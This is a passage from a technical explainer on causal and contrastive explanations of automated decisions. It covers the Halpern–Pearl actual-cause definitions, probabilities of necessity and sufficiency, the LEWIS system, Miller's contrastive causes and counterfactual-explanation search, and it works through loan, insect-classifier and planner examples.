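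The one-stage system has no intermediate variable to keep fixed, so only the pair meets all three conditions. Halpern calls each feature "part of a cause" and notes that such a part is often what people ordinarily call a cause. If the rule had been R := L and D, so that the bank refused only people with both problems, each feature would have been a cause by itself. The definition therefore separates cases where fixing one problem would have been enough from cases where the applicant had to fix both.

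Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions let W take values it never actually had, which caused trouble. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads a gun and B fires it, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B does nothing and C shoots the prisoner. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading the gun was a cause of death, because one could imagine that B had fired and C had not. The 2005 revision fixed this case, but critics found others. In one, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the antidote counts as a cause of the drinker's survival. Halpern's 2015 version prevents both results by allowing only actual values. (The antidote still counts as part of a cause, together with the absence of poison, which he thinks is not so unreasonable.)

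An applicant sometimes wants to know more than the actual cause of a decision. The low income caused the two-stage bank's refusal, but a higher income alone would not have led to an approval. An answer to "Why did the system refuse me rather than approve me?" may therefore need to cite both features, even when only one of them caused the refusal. Miller extends the Halpern–Pearl definition to questions with an explicit foil.

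### From causes to explanations

Whether an actual cause works as an explanation depends on what the person asking already knows, though whether it is a cause does not. Suppose Mr Johansson has lung cancer after working with asbestos for years. Someone who already knows about his job learns nothing from hearing about it again, and may need to hear how asbestos fibres lead to lung cancer. Someone who knows about the fibres may only need to hear about the job. Halpern and Pearl take this example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors in *Causes and Explanations* (2008; journal version 2005), and they build the listener's knowledge into their definition of explanation.

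They represent that knowledge as the set of situations the listener considers possible. In the basic version, the listener knows the model but not the values of its background factors. X = x then explains an outcome to this listener if:

1. The outcome occurs in every situation the listener considers possible.
2. In each of those situations where X = x is true, it is enough to cause the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the second condition.
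4. The listener considers it possible that X = x is true and also possible that it is false.

The fourth condition excludes anything the listener already knows, so an event has no explanation for someone who knows everything relevant.

Suppose an auditor understands the two-stage system and knows that it refused someone, but has not seen the application. The applicant may have had a low income, high debts or both. "The income was low" is an explanation, because a low income causes the refusal whenever it is present. Halpern and Pearl would call "the debts were high" only a partial explanation, because if the income was low too, the filter had already refused the applicant. They measure the goodness of a partial explanation by the probability that it is a cause, given that it is true. If 10 percent of the refused applicants with high debts also have low incomes, the goodness here is 0.9.

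The applicant knows the income and debts but not the rule, which is the opposite of the auditor's position. Halpern and Pearl's general definition covers this case by allowing an explanation to include part of the causal model, such as the fact that a filter rejects everyone below a certain income.

Halpern changed the definition in 2016, and *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) restates the new version. An explanation must now be sufficient, so setting X to x must produce the outcome in every situation under consideration. Only one element of the explanation has to belong to an actual cause. A low income therefore explains a refusal by the one-stage system, although it may be only part of the cause. The new version no longer requires an explanation to tell the listener something new, so anyone who wants that condition has to add it back.

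### Objections to the definition

The results depend on which variables the model contains. If an analyst models the two-stage system with only L, D and R, it looks exactly like the one-stage system, and the debts become part of the cause. Adding variables can also change the result. Suppose the one-stage system assigns each refusal a reason code ("income only", "debts only" or "both") and refuses whenever there is a code. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but each feature is now an actual cause by itself. The income qualifies because, if it were better and "debts only" stayed at its actual value of 0, no code would remain.

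Halpern, who gives a forest-fire version of this example, considers it a strength of the definition, since a modeller who includes variables for the mechanism presumably cares how the outcome came about. In the first part of *Causes and Explanations*, he and Pearl concede that "ultimately, the choice of model is a subjective one". Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) suggest in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* that if the answer stops changing as one adds more variables, that is a strong reason to accept the model. They suspect that extra variables matter only when they create new pathways, but they don't prove it. Halpern (2014) warns in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* that people can abuse the choice of variables. A bank, for example, could leave out an embarrassing one.

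The objection is weaker for software with a few readable stages, because anyone with the code can see that the filter exists. It is harder to answer for a neural network with no obvious list of steps.

Some results also seem wrong. Suppose an assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has put in an antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we keep the poison fixed, the drinker would have died without the antidote, so the antidote counts as an actual cause of survival. Most people would disagree, because without the antidote there would have been no poison. All three versions of the definition have this problem. Halpern (2008) concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations", and proposed adding a ranking of how normal situations are. A world with poison but no antidote contradicts the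 story, so it is less normal than the actual world and the modeller can ignore it.

This reply may rule out too much. To show that low income caused the two-stage refusal, we had to imagine the second stage passing an applicant with high debts, which would be a malfunction. If abnormal situations don't count, the reply seems to rule out low income as a cause as well as the antidote. A modeller could rank one situation as more abnormal than the other, but would need a reason to.

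Computation time is a more practical problem. Halpern proved that checking whether one variable's value is an actual cause is NP-complete, so every known method may need a search that grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 15 variables besides the decision, there are more than 14 million ways to sort them into those to change, those to keep fixed and those to leave alone. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* contains the first algorithm proven to find every actual cause and nothing else. It works backward from the opposite outcome to the combinations of values that would have produced it. Woydt and colleagues found it practical for random true-or-false models with up to 15 variables, but many decision models have far more inputs, and its worst-case running time is still exponential. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) offers faster search methods that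 also handle other kinds of model, but they only approximate the full set of causes.

### Explanations that people can act on

Beckers (2022) argues in *Causal Explanations and XAI* that an explanation of an AI decision should be a reliable guide to action and must therefore mention which variables people should leave alone.

The argument uses the loan example with an initial deposit added. Savings are 30 percent of income plus the deposit, and the bank still approves the loan if income plus five times savings reaches 225,000. Someone with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000, which gives a sum of 250,000 and an approval. Telling this person that their income and deposit are sufficient seems fair, but it is true only as long as nobody interferes with the savings. If they then decide that they don't need so much in savings and spend 20,000, the sum falls to 150,000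 and the bank refuses.

In Beckers's account, a sufficient explanation lists values that guarantee the decision, along with the variables that must be free of interference for the guarantee to hold. A counterfactual explanation contrasts the actual decision with a different one by combining a sufficient explanation for each. For the applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, the counterfactual explanation is that the income is 75,000 rather than 85,000, given a deposit of 2,500 and provided that savings remain determined by income and deposit. At an income of 85,000, the savings would be 28,000 and the sum would be exactly 225,000.

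A short counterfactual explanation isn't always available, so Beckers uses a weaker condition to define actual causes. An actual cause is part of a good sufficient explanation, and replacing it with the alternative value would not give an equally good one. Suppose an applicant has an income of 250,000 and a deposit of 50,000. The bank would have approved this person at any income, because the deposit alone contributes 250,000 to the sum. But an income of 250,000 guarantees approval even with no savings, while 200,000 does not. The income of 250,000 rather than 200,000 is therefore an actual cause of the approval. This would be useful to know for someone who plans to take a lower-paid job and spend their savings.

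Under this definition, the low income and the high debts are each a cause of the one-stage refusal by themselves, which is closer to how people talk than Halpern's "part of a cause". For the two-stage refusal, only the income is a cause under both this definition and Halpern's.

Beckers also uses actual causes to test for discrimination. Suppose Billy rejects every religious job applicant, Cindy rejects every non-religious one, and an applicant needs both to accept them. Nobody is hired, so changing an applicant's religion never changes the result, and a fairness test based on the but-for question detects no discrimination. But Billy rejected the religious applicants because of their religion. Halpern's definition also detects this, because if Cindy's acceptance is held fixed, a religious applicant would have been hired had they not been religious.

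Much of this apparatus is unnecessary if no feature affects any other. Beckers proves that the different notions of sufficiency then coincide, as do the different notions of counterfactual dependence and of actual cause. A program's input fields are independent in this way. But the theorem covers only models that consist of independent inputs and a decision, so you still need to look inside a two-stage system. Where features do affect one another, Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic causal model of the world, which hardly anyone has.

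### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Without the equations, the best answer is often a probability. Pearl defined three relevant ones. Suppose the feature is having a guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if the applicant can't. Let x mean that the applicant has a guarantor and x′ that they don't, and let y mean approval and y′ refusal. We write y[x] to mean that the bank would approve the applicant if x were true.

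| Probability | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity (PN) | P(y′[x′] \| x, y) | Of the approved applicants with a guarantor, what share would the bank have refused without one? |
| Sufficiency (PS) | P(y[x] \| x′, y′) | Of the refused applicants without a guarantor, what share would the bank have approved with one? |
| Necessity and sufficiency (PNS) | P(y[x], y′[x′]) | Of all applicants, what share would the bank approve with a guarantor and refuse without one? |

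Each of these compares what would happen to the same person in two situations. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) therefore places PN and PS on the third level of that hierarchy. As the two-coin example showed, a trial may reveal little about them.

A trial can still narrow the range for PNS. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, give these bounds:

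> max(0, P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(x′))) ≤ PNS ≤ min(P(y | do(x)), P(y′ | do(x′)))

Say the bank would approve 70 percent of applicants if everyone had a guarantor and 30 percent if nobody did. The lower bound is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The upper bound is the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 0.3, which are both 0.7. For 100 applicants, the two extremes look like this:

| The bank would approve the applicant... | At the lower bound | At the upper bound |
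|---|---|---|
| only with a guarantor | 40 | 70 |
| either way | 30 | 0 |
| neither way | 30 | 0 |
| only without a guarantor | 0 | 30 |

Both columns give 70 approvals with a guarantor and 30 without. The upper extreme requires a guarantor to harm 30 people, which is hard to believe. If we assume monotonicity, meaning that a guarantor never turns an approval into a refusal, PNS is exactly 0.4.

The trial results alone place no limits on PN or PS. If chance alone also determines which of the bank's ordinary applicants have guarantors, PN must be between 0.57 and 1, and also assuming monotonicity fixes it at 0.57. Tian and Pearl mention a legal use of the same reasoning, in which courts have often accepted that an exposure caused a person's illness if it more than doubles the risk. Without confounding, PN is always above one half in such cases, so the rule is cautious.

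Records and experiments together can reveal more than either does alone. In the earlier drug example, a relative wanted to know whether the drug would have saved a patient who died untreated. The true probability was about 2 percent, but neither the hospital's records nor a trial puts any limit on that figure on its own. A trial would show that 2,500 of the 10,000 patients would survive if everyone took the drug, and the records show that 2,150 of those were treated patients who lived. The other 350 were untreated. Even if all 350 died, they would be only 7 percent of the 4,830 untreated deaths. The relative could therefore learn that the drug would probably not have helped, without anyone knowing who was resistant.

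The bounds are useful when an analyst has only records, or when the question is about a real guarantor, whose support might also affect the size of the loan or the applicant's savings. They are unnecessary when the analyst can run the bank's software twice on each application, changing only the guarantor field, and count the results.

Tian and Pearl's formulas cover features and outcomes with two values each. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extended them to more than two values, and *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proved that the extended bounds are the tightest possible given the data. Narrowing them further requires additional assumptions. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does this using incomplete knowledge of the causal structure, and *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian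 Networks* (2024) makes stronger assumptions to get single values for PN and PS. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) connects graded answers to Halpern's definition with a score that, under the paper's assumptions, is positive exactly when a candidate meets his first two conditions.

### LEWIS

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents LEWIS (named after David Lewis), a working system that uses these probabilities. It fills in a sentence template with a feature's actual value, an alternative value, the actual decision, its foil, and the probability that the alternative value would have led to the foil.

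For someone whose loan the software refused, LEWIS calculates a sufficiency score, which is Pearl's probability of sufficiency (PS) for people with given characteristics. In the paper's example, a refused applicant called Maeve would have had a 28 percent chance of approval if the purpose of her loan had been furniture. For someone the software approved, LEWIS calculates a necessity score. An approved applicant, Irrfan, would have had a 53 percent chance of refusal with a worse credit history. LEWIS can also calculate both scores for a subgroup or the whole population.

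On a dataset of 1,000 German credit records, credit history and the state of the applicant's current account had sufficiency scores close to 1 but low necessity scores. Galhotra and colleagues think this makes sense because improving either one often turns a failed application into a successful one, while a successful application usually has several things in its favour and can still succeed without one of them.

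The main practical advantage of LEWIS is that it does not need the equations of the causal model. It does need representative data on inputs and decisions, and a causal diagram to show which other variables to adjust for. If the software is also monotonic, meaning that a higher value of a feature never makes the decision less favorable, LEWIS can estimate exact scores. Otherwise it can only give bounds on them.

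Counterfactuals in LEWIS describe changes in the world, not only changes to the input fields, so a feature can score highly even if the software never uses it, as long as it affects features the software does use. Galhotra and colleagues mention an online shop that set prices by how close customers lived to a competitor's stores. The software had no data on income, but people who lived far from those stores paid more and tended to be poorer.

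To check the scores, Galhotra and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial credit records from known equations and found that LEWIS's estimates were similar to the true values. When they broke the monotonicity assumption, the estimates stayed within 5 percent of the true values as long as the violation was moderate. SHAP, a widely used method for scoring features, gave age and sex scores near zero because they affected the decision only through other features, while LEWIS detected their influence. SHAP's scores are defensible if the question is how the software uses its inputs. Real data had no known true values, so the researchers mostly checked whether the results agreed with intuition and earlier studies, which is weaker evidence.

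Ordinary decision software would either approve or refuse a given set of inputs, so Maeve's 28 percent reflects uncertainty about how her other details would have changed. LEWIS estimates the percentage from other people's records, so it is closer to a success rate among similar applicants than to a fact about Maeve.

Beckers's objection about savings also applies here. LEWIS's sufficiency score assumes that nobody interferes with the other variables, but the sentence template doesn't mention this. An applicant who acts on a high score but also spends some savings could still be refused. A related method in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) relies on the same assumption. The paper argues that necessity and sufficiency underlie all successful explanations and uses them to unify several existing techniques.

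The causal diagram is the other weak point. If the user doesn't provide one, LEWIS assumes no confounding, and its scores become comparisons of approval rates among similar people. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) considers that assumption likely to be false in credit rating, and uses an algorithm to infer the diagram from the data instead. The algorithm also needs assumptions, because data alone cannot determine which variables affect which.

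## Miller's definition of a contrastive explanation

Halpern and Pearl's definition identifies the causes of one event, such as a refusal, but doesn't include a foil. Miller adds one, so the question becomes why the fact occurred instead of the foil. The answer gives the values some variables had and the values they would have needed for the foil to happen. For the loan applicant earning 75,000 dollars, the answer could be that the salary was 75,000, whereas approval would have required 85,000.

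### "Rather than" and "but"

Following the philosopher Petri Ylikoski, Miller distinguishes two questions. A counterfactual question has the form "Why P rather than Q?" and concerns one case, in which P happened and Q did not. A bi-factual question has the form "Why P here but Q there?" and concerns two cases, one in which P happened and one in which Q did. "Why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me?" is counterfactual, and "Why did the bank refuse me but approve my neighbour?" is bi-factual. (Miller's 2018 version called these "alternative" and "congruent" questions.)

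P and Q need to be incompatible only in a counterfactual question. In a bi-factual question, they can even be the same outcome. For example, someone might expect two different applications to get different decisions and want to know why the bank refused both.

People ask bi-factual questions about AI systems. Miller cites a 2019 study of diagnostic software in intensive care, in which some clinicians wanted to see past patients who had similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. He knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed such questions. Many systems answered "why not?" questions, but most made no explicit use of the difference between fact and foil. He mentions the game-playing agents of Madumal and colleagues as an exception.

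### Five conditions for a contrastive cause

Let M be an SCM and u the values of its background factors in the actual case. X is a set of one or more variables, x their actual values and y some contrasting values. A partial cause is an actual cause or part of one. For a counterfactual question, the pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ is a contrastive cause of ⟨P, Q⟩ if it meets five conditions:

1. X = x is a partial cause of P in (M, u). The values cited helped to produce the fact.
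2. (M, u) ⊨ ¬Q. The foil did not happen.
3. For some non-empty set of variables W and some values w, X = y is a partial cause of Q in (M with W set to w, u). Some intervention would have produced the foil, and the contrasting values would have helped to cause it.
4. (X = x) ∩ (X = y) = ∅. No variable has the same value on both sides.
5. X is maximal. No larger set of variables meets the first four conditions.

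The fourth condition is Lipton's Difference Condition, and the model fills the two gaps Lipton left in it. A value now corresponds to a different value of the same variable, so the modeller's choice of variables determines what corresponds to what. The third condition covers questions with no second actual case to compare, like the one about the thermometer.

Miller uses Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause but notes that another could replace it. He claims to prove only that his conditions have properties philosophers generally expect, not that they are the right conditions. For example, one of his theorems is that if we take all the contrastive causes that are consistent with one another and give their variables the contrasting values, the foil happens and the fact doesn't.

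### Why a bee rather than a fly?

Miller's main example is an imaginary program that classifies pictures of insects and spiders by five features:

| Output | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

If the features match a row exactly, the program outputs that row's name. Otherwise it outputs "unknown". The SCM models this decision, so its arrows run from the features to the output. A model of nature would have different arrows, because an animal's genes make it a bee and also give it four wings.

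Suppose the program labels a picture "bee". Each of the five features is by itself an actual cause of that output, since changing any one of them would mean the picture no longer matched the bee row. But if someone asks why the output was "bee" rather than "fly", the fourth condition removes the legs and both facts about the eyes, which are the same for bees and flies, and leaves only the stinger and the wings.

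Changing only one of them does not produce a fly:

| Change to the bee's features | Output |
|---|---|
| Remove the stinger | Unknown |
| Reduce the wings from four to two | Unknown |
| Do both | Fly |

An answer that cites only the stinger is therefore true but misleading, because it suggests that a bee without a stinger would count as a fly. The fifth condition requires the largest possible difference, but as written it doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't join the two features. The first condition requires part of an actual cause, and an actual cause contains nothing superfluous. Removing the stinger is enough to lose the output "bee", so no actual cause includes both the stinger and the wings. The definition gives two separate contrastive causes, which is also how Miller lists them, and the listener has to know that the foil requires both changes.

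Miller also defines a "sufficient" version, which allows causes to contain superfluous parts. With this version, the stinger and wings qualify together, and the fifth condition selects the pair. But if the foil is "unknown", this version wrongly selects all five features, because all of them could have been different and the largest difference therefore includes them all. A different number of legs would have been enough to get that output. The original version handles this question well, giving five one-feature answers that each work alone.

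The trouble comes from asking for the largest difference. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) instead defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features such that the prediction is no longer guaranteed once they are free to vary. In its example, a program predicts that someone will read a text rather than skip it. The explanation is the text's length, because the prediction would change if the text were long instead of short. For the insect program, the smallest change that reaches a named foil involves the stinger and wings for "fly" and any single feature for "unknown", which seems right in both cases. Miller also informally describes a contrastive cause as the minimum number of changes needed to make the foil true, which fits this approach better than his fifth condition does.

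### What the listener already knows

A contrastive cause becomes a contrastive explanation when it tells the listener something new. As in Halpern and Pearl's account, K is the set of situations the listener considers possible. The pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ explains why P rather than Q to this listener if:

1. P is true and Q is false in every situation in K.
2. In each of those situations where X = x, the pair is a contrastive cause, in the "sufficient" sense, of ⟨P, Q⟩.
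3. No smaller set of variables meets the second condition.
4. The listener is unsure whether X had the value x, and also unsure whether X would have had the value y in the hypothetical case.

*Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) points out that these conditions correspond one to one with Halpern and Pearl's but use pairs in place of single events.

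Suppose the program outputs "unknown" for a spider that has lost a leg. The listener knows that the picture shows eight eyes and no stinger but is unsure about the rest. Miller's explanation of why the output was "unknown" rather than "spider" is that the animal has seven legs and the program requires eight. It leaves out the eyes, which are the same in both cases and already known to the listener.

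The result for the bee and the fly is stranger, because the question has no explanation in this basic version. The listener knows how the program works, and only one combination of features produces "bee", so they can work out from the output that the picture had a stinger and four wings. An explanation would tell them nothing new, so the fourth condition fails.

People who ask such questions usually haven't seen the table. Miller accounts for this as Halpern and Pearl did, by letting an explanation include part of the model. In his example, a second program compares human labels with the classifier's outputs and passes any picture for which either is "unknown". Someone who knows the label and the output but not this rule asks why a picture passed instead of failing, and the explanation is the rule.

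### When the software changes between two decisions

Bi-factual questions need only four conditions, because both outcomes happened and no hypothetical case is needed. X = x must be a partial cause of P in the first case, and X = y must be a partial cause of Q in the second. As before, no variable in X can have the same value in both cases, and X must be maximal. If the program labelled one picture "bee" and another "fly", the answer is again the stinger and the wings.

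The two cases may also involve different versions of the software. Each half of the answer then contains equations as well as values:

> ⟨(equations behind P, X = x), (equations behind Q, Y = y)⟩

The conditions apply to both parts, so an equation that is the same in both versions can't appear in the answer.

In Miller's example, a picture has all the features of a bee except that it shows only five legs. The old version of the classifier finds no matching row and outputs "unknown". After an update, the program can also use human labels. Somebody has labelled the picture "bee", and the new version outputs "bee". (The update as first described only checks labels against outputs, so the example works only if the new version also uses them to classify.) The contrastive cause is

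> ⟨(old rule for the output, no values), (new rule for the output, label = bee)⟩

Although the five legs are the reason the old version failed, they do not appear in the explanation because they are the same in both runs. In words, the output changed because the program now takes labels into account and this picture had the label "bee".

The same reasoning applies to the bank. Suppose it used to approve loans at a sum of 190,000 and then raised the threshold to 225,000. Someone whose salary and balance stay the same, with a sum of 200,000, would get a loan before the change and be refused afterwards. Only the new threshold answers the question "Why did you approve me then but refuse me now?" Citing the applicant's salary would correctly answer a different question, but it would not explain this difference, because the salary did not change.

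### Temple's objection and the presupposition theorem

Temple held that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied with the high-altitude race, and also argued that answering the two questions takes different amounts of knowledge. Explaining "P and not Q" requires explaining both P and not-Q. For the burning barn, the explanation would include the oxygen and everything else that contributed to the fire.

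The insect program allows a direct comparison. A picture that gets the output "bee" can't also get "fly", so "bee and not fly" is true exactly when "bee" is true and has the same actual causes, which are all five features. Temple's question therefore leads to five causes and the contrastive question to two. Miller adds that someone who can see only the four wings cannot say what caused the output "bee", but can still explain why it was "bee" rather than "fly". (He concedes that in such a small table they could infer the other features.)

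A defender of Temple could reply that both questions have the same five causes and that a considerate speaker mentions only the useful ones. Lipton gave a more specific account of what gets left out, holding that to explain why P rather than Q is to explain P on the assumption that one of the two happened. Miller states this as a theorem about a model restricted so that exactly one of P and Q is always true, written M ⊨ P ⊕ Q. X = x is an actual cause of P in the restricted model if and only if ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ is a contrastive cause of ⟨P, Q⟩ in the original model for some y.

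For the insect program, the restriction removes every combination of features except the bee row and the fly row. The legs and eyes can no longer vary, and the stinger and wings can only change together. In this smaller world, the answer to an ordinary "why bee?" is the stinger and the wings as a single cause, so the theorem fits the "sufficient" version of the definition better than the original.

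The theorem partly supports Temple, because it turns a contrastive question into an ordinary why-question. But the foil has to be included as an assumption about what could have happened. Adding "and not Q" to the fact P isn't enough, because P already rules out Q.

### Questions about plans

Miller also applies his definition to planning software, which chooses actions to reach goals. His example has three actions:

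| Action | Requires | Serves |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | Condition 1 | Goal 1 or goal 3 |
| Action 2 | Condition 2 | Goal 2 or goal 3 |
| Action 3 | Nothing | Makes condition 2 true |

Suppose that goal 1 is the only goal, both conditions hold, and the planner chooses action 1. Why did it choose action 1 rather than action 2? The contrastive cause is that it had goal 1 and not goal 2, when the reverse would have led to action 2. The conditions drop out because they would be the same either way. If the listener already knows about goal 1, the explanation shrinks to the absence of goal 2. (In Miller's text goal 3 is also a goal, but by his own equations the planner would then choose action 2 as well.)

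A bi-factual question about the same planner has a different kind of answer. One could ask why the planner chose action 1 on one occasion and action 2 on another, when goal 3 was its only goal both times. The explanation is that on each occasion, only the condition for the action it chose was met.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, investigated what people actually ask about plans. Fifteen people from outside the field watched animations of a family crossing a river, trucks and aeroplanes delivering packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. They wrote down 168 questions, of which 157 were why-questions. The researchers classified 151 of them, or 90 percent, as contrastive questions about the plan:

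| What the question was about | Number |
|---|---|
| Why the plan used an action, rather than not using it | 75 |
| Why it used one action rather than another | 35 |
| Why it left out an action, rather than using it | 17 |
| The timing or order of actions | 24 |
| Other questions | 17 |

The 90 percent figure depends heavily on the first row. When a participant asked why an action was in the plan without naming an alternative, the researchers supplied "rather than not being used", which would make almost any why-question contrastive. Only the 35 questions in the second row, about a fifth of the total, contrast one specific action with another. The study is better evidence that people ask "why" far more often than "how" or "what". The instructions for two of the three videos allowed only questions about the plan's decisions, but 65 of the 67 questions for the unrestricted video were still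 why-questions.

Krarup and colleagues answer such questions by adding the foil to the planning problem as a constraint, running the planner again and showing the two plans side by side. In their warehouse example, robots called Tom and Jerry have to deliver two pallets. The original plan takes 20.003 units of time, and Jerry delivers both. A user asks why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, since he passes the shelf where it is stored. If Tom has to load it, the best plan the planner finds takes 23.502. Tom first has to prepare the destination shelf, which he can't do while holding a pallet, and then come back for the second pallet. Meanwhile, Jerry has to wait until Tom is out of the way.

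This shows the user how much longer the foil would take, but not why. The system highlights the actions that differ and leaves the user to work out why they matter. In a second study, ten people used the system with the highlighting and ten used it without. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. Both groups could make the planner try their suggestions, so the comparison measures the value of the highlighting, not of replanning. Several participants wanted more reasoning, and one expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

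Replanning can also reveal that the original decision was poor. In tests with randomly generated questions, many plans for the harder problems improved when the system imposed the foil, because the planner's first plan had not been optimal. In those cases, the right answer to "why A rather than B?" was that B would have been better. The decision would still have a contrastive cause under Miller's definition, which concerns how a decision came about, whether or not it was good.

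### What the definition takes for granted

Miller assumes "an explainer with complete knowledge" talking to a listener who knows less. This assumption is realistic for a table with four rows or a bank's formula, but it is much stronger for a causal model of the world or a neural network.

The foil must also be possible. Suppose someone asks why the program said "bee" rather than "wasp", when no intervention on the features could have produced "wasp". The third condition then fails, and there is no contrastive cause. Miller accepts this result and thinks the questioner should be told that the foil is impossible. Checking whether a foil is possible is easy in a small table but can be harder in planning. Krarup and colleagues' planner failed to solve 86 of 840 constrained problems within the time limit. None of the 86 was provably unsolvable, so the planner may just have needed more time. Their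 system reports the failure and leaves the user to interpret it.

The definitions also lack a general algorithm. Checking for an actual cause is already NP-hard (at least as difficult as any NP-complete problem), and finding a contrastive cause also requires searching through hypothetical situations. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. It defines several versions of "why P but not Q?" in propositional logic, analyses how hard each is to compute, and implements them with answer set programming, a method for solving logical search problems. The logical formulas need not record the steps that led to a decision, so this approach may not distinguish the one-stage bank from the two-stage one.

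### Explanation without a named foil

In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Columbia University technical report R-135), Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) compare the actual case with what is normal. They accept that the foil matters, since "Why is growth in the United States 2 percent?" has one answer for someone who expected 5 percent and another for someone thinking of countries whose economies are shrinking. But their formal version of a why-question contains only the outcome, the evidence and a list of variables that might explain the outcome.

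Their basic quantity is the natural total effect of a set of variables Z on an outcome Y:

> NTE(Z, Y | u) = average over u′ of [Y with Z as in u − Y with Z as in u′]

Here u stands for the background factors of the actual case and u′ for those of a case drawn at random from the population. The values of Z come from the random case, and everything else about the individual stays the same. Z can contain several variables, so the measure also works for the one-stage refusal, where neither feature alone made a difference.

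To divide the effect among single variables, Lee and colleagues use Shapley values, which come from game theory. They introduce the variables one at a time, record how much each one adds, and average the results over every possible order. The loan example shows how this works. The applicant's sum is 200,000. Suppose the average applicant has a salary of 85,000 and a balance of 28,000, which gives a sum of 225,000. The 25,000 gap divides up like this:

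| Order | Due to salary | Due to balance |
|---|---|---|
| Salary first | 25,000 | 0 |
| Balance first | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Average | 17,500 | 7,500 |

If the salary is changed first, raising it to 85,000 also raises the balance to 28,000, which closes the whole gap. If the balance is changed first, the extra 3,000 dollars adds 15,000 to the sum, and the salary adds the other 10,000. The salary gets most of the credit because raising it also raises the balance. Under the bank's formula alone, the balance would get most of the credit, since it accounts for 15,000 of the gap.

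Lee and colleagues prove that their scores have three desirable properties. First, a variable that could not have affected the outcome, given what is known about the case, scores zero. Second, any variable that another method with the first property could detect almost always gets a nonzero score. Third, unusual causes score higher than ordinary ones. For example, oxygen gets little credit for a forest fire because nearly every comparison case has oxygen too. Miller's definition contains nothing like the third property.

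But the scores are the same whatever foil the questioner has in mind. If the bank refuses most applicants, the scores mainly describe how this applicant differs from others the bank also refused, which doesn't answer "why refuse me rather than approve me?" None of the three properties tests for this problem.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two programs to recognise coloured digits, one on colour images and one on greyscale versions. Every zero was white, so hue could not have affected how either program classified a zero. Shapley values based on association alone were identical for the two programs. Values based on interventions differed between the programs, but still attributed the colour program's classification of zeros partly to hue. The counterfactual scores avoided this mistake, but not decisively, because the experimental data only let the researchers calculate a range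 for the scores, and for zeros that range included no effect. Computation is also difficult, since the number of sets of variables to consider doubles with each variable added.

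## Counterfactual explanations computed from the decision model alone

The definitions of actual and contrastive causes require an SCM, and few analysts have one that covers both the software and the world. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a method that needs only the decision model and its input. The method looks for the nearest counterfactual, which is the input most similar to the actual one among those that would have led to a different decision. They wanted companies to be able to explain a refusal to a customer without revealing how their software works. The explanation was meant to help the customer understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

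### Searching for the nearest counterfactual

Someone who trains a neural network holds the training examples fixed and adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are right. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input until the output reaches a target. If x is the actual input and y′ the target output, they solve

> arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

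Here f is the decision model, x′ is a candidate input, and d measures how far the candidate is from x. The squared term penalises a candidate whose output misses the target y′, which serves as the foil, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In practice, the algorithm finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. The search can get stuck on a candidate that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the algorithm starts from several random points and keeps the best result.

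For yes-or-no decisions, Karimi and colleagues write the problem as

> minimise dist(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x) and x′ ∈ P

where h is the decision and P is an optional set of plausible inputs.

The applicant with a salary of 75,000 dollars and a balance of 25,000 was 25,000 short of the bank's threshold. Karimi and colleagues give two counterfactuals that each change one feature. The bank would have approved the loan if the salary had been 100,000, or if the balance had been 30,000. Either change brings the sum to exactly 225,000.

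### How the distance measure picks the answer

Which of these is nearest depends on how one measures distance:

| Distance measure | Nearest approved salary | Nearest approved balance |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes, both in dollars | 75,000 | 30,000 |
| Sum of the changes, with salary in thousands of dollars | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Straight-line (Euclidean) distance, both in dollars | 75,962 | 29,808 |
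| Largest single change, both in dollars | 79,167 | 29,167 |

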